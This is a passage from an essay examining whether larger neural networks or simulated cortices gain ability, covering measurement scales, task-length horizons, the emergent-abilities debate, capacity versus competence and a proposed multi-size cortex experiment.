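Seol argues that making a network larger can't make up for missing structure. Nearly all leading AI systems are Transformers, a design that repeats one kind of layer and lets every token draw information from the others. Seol compares the Transformer to the hippocampus, which links the elements of a memory, and thinks developers have mistaken it for a whole cortex. In his view, a much larger Transformer would still lack good equivalents of the parts that handle hearing, working memory and the choice of actions. He proposes joining modules with different structures, each suited to its task.

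His best evidence comes from image recognition. Convolutional networks, which engineers modelled loosely on the visual cortex, detect small local patterns and combine them into larger ones. Because this structure is built in, they needed much less data to learn to recognise images than later designs such as the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into a grid of patches and processes them like words in a sentence.

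But the Vision Transformer's results count against the word "can't". It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when Google researchers trained it on about 1.3 million images, but better when they trained it on around 300 million. Enough data made up for the missing structure, at least on that task. The perception errors in *Humanity's First Exam* fit Seol's view that today's models handle images poorly, but they could equally come from training that relied mostly on text.

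Structure and data can partly substitute for each other. A faithful simulated cortex would start with structure that evolution has refined over millions of years, so it might need much less data than a Transformer to reach the same ability. How much it would gain from being larger is a separate question. Answering it would require an experiment like those Kaplan and Hoffmann ran on language models, training the same cortical learning method at many sizes.

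## What size can and cannot tell us about ability

An experiment on cortices of many sizes would need a score for ability. IQ, the most familiar score, does not support statements like "twice as intelligent".

### A score without a zero

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by the arithmetic they allow. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers has meaning. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* gives the example of the Mohs scale of hardness, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. The step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 9 to 10. On an interval scale, equal differences represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. *On the Measurement of Movement Difficulty* uses the Celsius scale as an example. Its zero is the melting point of ice, so water at 20°C isn't twice as hot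 as water at 10°C. "Twice as much" has meaning only on a ratio scale, such as length or weight, which has a true zero.

According to *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, IQ scores are at best ordinal, meaning that they only rank people. Nobody has shown that the step from 100 to 115 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. The size of a point is also a convention. *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* lists a standard deviation of 15 points for the Wechsler tests and 16 for the Culture Fair test, so the same rank can be 130 on a Wechsler test and 132 on the Culture Fair. *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders* recounts that Binet, who devised the first practical intelligence test, knew his scale did not strictly measure intelligence but thought it was as good as a true measure for practical purposes.

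Binet was right that a ranking is enough for choosing which pupils need help, but it isn't enough for drawing a growth curve. Suppose four simulated cortices attempt the same tasks, and we record the longest task length that each can finish half of the time. Three researchers report these lengths on different scales. The first awards 15 points for each doubling of the length. The second gives the length in hours. The third assumes that each hour of a task involves one choice between two options, and counts the possible sequences of choices from which the cortex has to find the right one.

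| Size | Points | Hours | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 115 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 130 | 4 | 16 |
| 8 | 145 | 8 | 256 |

Returns to size are logarithmic when measured in points, linear in hours and exponential in sequences. The cortices are the same in every column, so saying that intelligence grows exponentially with size means little without naming the score.

### Measures with units of their own

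A score is harder to relabel when its unit means something outside the test. Task length has such a unit, because an hour of a person's work is an hour on any test. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* specifies that a thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people could divide them up. This rule helps us distinguish enlarging a cortex from copying it.

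But task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert that long. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. The times for human experts are also uncertain. Fithian notes that 29% of METR's tasks use an expert's estimate because there were no valid timings, and ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

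An error rate has a true zero, so "half as many errors" is meaningful, but the rate depends on the questions. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model with 14 billion parameters answered 90.5% of the questions correctly on one mathematics benchmark and 13.3% on another, though the makers of both said they were testing mathematical reasoning.

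Zhou and colleagues tried to build ratio scales that don't depend on the choice of benchmark. They rated more than 16,000 questions on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. With each level up a scale, roughly a tenth as many people can answer a question. A model's ability is approximately the level at which it gets half of the questions right. In two families of models, the two largest differed only marginally in ability, which suggests diminishing returns.

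The shape of the curve depends on whether ability is measured by level or by how few people can answer a question. The level is a logarithm of that rarity, so a straight line in levels is an exponential in rarity. Zhou and colleagues want level 6 to count as twice as demanding as level 3, but a thousand times fewer people can answer a level 6 question. Even a gain of 0.3 levels means answering questions that only half as many people can answer.

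The remaining option is to fix a result and measure how large a network has to be to reach it. This needs only a pass mark, not a scale of ability. It works well for comparing designs, since one design may pass with a quarter of the neurons another needs. But a growth curve needs several pass marks, and somebody has to decide how far apart in ability they are.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of score

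AI researchers have argued over "emergent" abilities, which several of them described in 2022. Small language models lacked these abilities, and larger ones seemed to acquire them suddenly. If a network can gain an ability at an unpredictable size, a larger simulated cortex might do something that could not be predicted from smaller ones.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring had produced most of the jumps. Suppose a task requires a number with L digits and gives credit only if every digit is right. If a network gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p^L. If p rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98% as networks get larger, the score on a five-digit number rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. The average number of correct digits rises from 2.5 to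 3.5, 4.5 and 4.9, with no jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits, the same answers showed steady improvement. When they added more test questions, they found that even the smallest models were right slightly more often than chance. They also examined the abilities other researchers had labelled emergent on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. Over 92% of these appeared under two scores, one requiring an exact match and the other giving all or nothing for a multiple-choice answer. A pass mark can also make slow growth look like a sudden jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a hidden score that rises with the logarithm of size. The benchmark reports only whether that score is above a threshold, so the reported result jumps from 0 to 1.

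Others think this explains too much away. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects to the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps. If four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the results would fall below the formula's threshold, although most people would call the last step a jump.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same text. On four sets of exam questions and word problems, every model did no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. On the two exam sets, the threshold remained even when they scored the probability each model gave to the right answer, a measure that can change smoothly. Models with the same loss did equally well whatever their size, so a smaller network could reach the threshold with more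 training.

The best explanation so far for sudden jumps in ability is chance variation between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small networks to add long numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. They then tested the networks on numbers longer than any in training. At many sizes, the networks split into one group that had learned a general method and another that had not. The split remained under a continuous score, so it was not produced by pass-or-fail scoring. The share of networks that succeeded rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one network at each size could easily see a sudden jump where the chance of success had risen only a little.

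A single network can gain an ability abruptly while the average return to size stays smooth. Such a jump is not evidence of exponential returns, because any rising curve could produce it.

### Capacity and competence

A structure's capacity, meaning what it could learn, is different from its competence, meaning what it has learned. A network may go from random output to fluent prose during training without any change in its number of parameters. Similarly, a six-year-old's brain has already reached about 90% of its adult volume, but most of the child's education is still ahead.

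Size puts an upper limit on capacity. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each can't store more than 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes, however well anyone trains it. Competence can't exceed capacity, so size also limits competence, at least for a network working without notes or other outside help. But size sets no minimum on competence, so a human-sized network with random synapses, such as CerebroSim, can have none at all.

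Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, tracked how language models gain abilities during training. The models had 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten of each size trained from different random seeds. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. In models that learned the task, the probability given to the correct number stayed close to zero for thousands of training steps and then rose sharply. Some small models never learned it.

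The jump coincided with a change in some of the model's attention heads, the parts that select which earlier tokens to use. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the model as it was just before the jump. On the tasks they tested, this recovered most of the ability without adding any parameters.

Comparing finished models by size can therefore be badly misleading. Du and colleagues point out that LLaMA-13B outperformed GPT-3 on the MMLU exam, even though GPT-3 has 13 times as many parameters. Phi-3-mini similarly caught up with Chinchilla.

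### Common errors of inference

People who argue from size often credit it with the effects of other traits that changed along with it. Humans, for example, differ from chimpanzees in language and brain design as well as in brain size. Statistical corrections can help separate these effects when there are many species to compare, but not when a change happened only once.

Others take a relation between species and apply it to individuals. A curve steep enough to explain the gap between chimpanzees and people by brain size alone greatly overstates the advantage a larger brain gives one person over another. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander moves from animals' neuron counts to people's IQs and then to AI parameters as if all three showed the same relation, though he acknowledges that nobody has checked whether people with higher IQs have more neurons. The relations could share a cause, but each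 needs its own evidence because species differ in ways that two people do not.

The most tempting error is to extrapolate beyond the observed range, because the forecast is about cortices that don't exist. The estimate that a doubled brain would have an IQ of 127 comes from people whose brains are mostly within 25% of the average size. Extrapolating can also give too low an answer. Yudkowsky describes the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team tested in Chicago in 1942. As the team pulled out a control rod in six-inch steps, the radiation rose and levelled off each time. After a further twelve-inch pull, it kept rising and doubled every two minutes. Someone who had only the earlier readings would have expected it to level off again. Fermi predicted the change because he understood how the neutrons behaved, and nobody understands a cortex nearly that well.

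### Detail, storage and larger bodies

In *Are bigger brains better?* (2009), Lars Chittka and Jeremy Niven argue against judging ability by brain size. Models of neural circuits suggest that some abilities found in insects, such as telling small numbers apart and sorting things into categories, need very few neurons, which raises the question of what large brains are for.

Chittka and Niven argue that large animals need larger neurons for physical reasons, so some of a bigger brain's extra volume adds no new processing. Much of the rest repeats existing circuits. Chittka told Live Science that bigger brains often have no more complexity, "just an endless repetition of the same neural circuits". This repetition makes the senses more precise, adds detail to perception, lets more processing happen in parallel and increases storage. Chittka and Niven doubt that these gains produce new kinds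 of behaviour, and think that modules and the connections between them may matter more.

But storage and parallel processing are significant gains. In Hawkins's theory, much of an animal's intelligence comes from having a larger memory. Experiments on artificial networks also suggest that adding more of the same parts can produce a new ability. When Zhao and colleagues increased the number of attention heads per layer from one to two, some networks could suddenly add numbers longer than those in their training. Chittka and Niven are more convincing when they warn that a larger brain may be due to a larger body, though a simulated cortex wouldn't have this problem.

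### Why size is still worth measuring

Although size is an imperfect guide to a network's ability, it is useful because engineers know it before training begins. Du and colleagues showed that loss is a better guide, but engineers can't measure it until they have trained the network.

Within a fixed design and training method, size also predicts ability quite well. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, all ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned to continue the sequence, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Zhao and colleagues partly reset two language models 80 times each and retrained them on the same mixture of news and exam questions. Only some runs of the model with half a billion parameters relearned how to answer multiple-choice questions, while runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently did. Zhou and colleagues found that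 models' scores for knowledge depended mostly on size, while training a model to reason step by step did more for logic and mathematics.

A system can also be too small to learn a task. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks perfectly added numbers of the lengths they were trained on, but never learned to add longer ones. Making the networks wider did not help, because the task required more layers. A reasonable first question about whether a system might be capable of a task is therefore whether it is large enough.

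### An experiment with a learning cortex

Yudkowsky wants each side in the debate about AI growth to state its curve and say which observations would refute it. For a larger cortex, the test would be to train one cortical model at several sizes. It would need a learning rule that works, which no large cortical simulation has yet had. The researchers would then have to settle several things before the first run:

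- **Size.** They could start with a cortex of about 13 million neurons, roughly a mouse's, and build versions 2, 4, 8 and 16 times as large. One series would widen the sheet and another would add levels of hierarchy, since theory predicts different returns from the two.
- **Learning.** Every version would use the same rule and have the same experience. A second set of runs would increase experience in proportion to size, to show how much a lack of data had held the larger versions back.
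- **Repetition.** Each size would need perhaps 20 runs with different random seeds. Suppose the chance of learning a task is 40% at one size and 60% at the next. With one run of each, there is a 36% chance that only the larger one succeeds, which looks like a sudden jump, and a 16% chance that only the smaller one does.
- **Score.** The researchers would publish the tasks and the score in advance, so that nobody could choose a scale afterwards to get the curve they wanted. Task length would be a reasonable main score, with partial credit recorded as well.

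*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) similarly recommends comparing language models of different sizes and seeds on the same prompts, to distinguish the effect of a scoring threshold from a real change in what the network has learned.

Suppose the smallest cortex can complete 10-minute tasks half of the time, and the next one 14-minute tasks. The growth curves then predict these results for the larger versions:

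| Returns to size | 4 times | 8 times | 16 times | Effect of each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 18 min | 22 min | 26 min | Adds 4 minutes |
| Power law, exponent 0.49 | 20 min | 27 min | 38 min | Multiplies length by 1.4 |
| Linear | 22 min | 38 min | 70 min | Adds twice as much as the last doubling |
| Exponential | 27 min | 105 min | 26 hours | Squares the previous growth factor |

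At four times the original size, the predictions are so close that noise could hide the difference. An exponential this steep would be unmistakable at 16 times, but telling a logarithm from a weak power law might require even larger versions.

The experiment could also test a gentler exponential without building a human-sized cortex. If ability doubled with every 16 billion neurons added, the number in a human cortex, going from 13 million neurons to 208 million would raise it by less than 1%. Any clear improvement would rule out that curve over this range. If ability instead rose fourfold, an exponential steep enough to explain the gain would make a human-sized cortex more able than the mouse-sized one by a factor with 50 digits. Any substantial gain would therefore make a single exponential from mouse size to human size very hard to believe. Returns could still become exponential above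 human size, but only runs at that scale could show whether they do.
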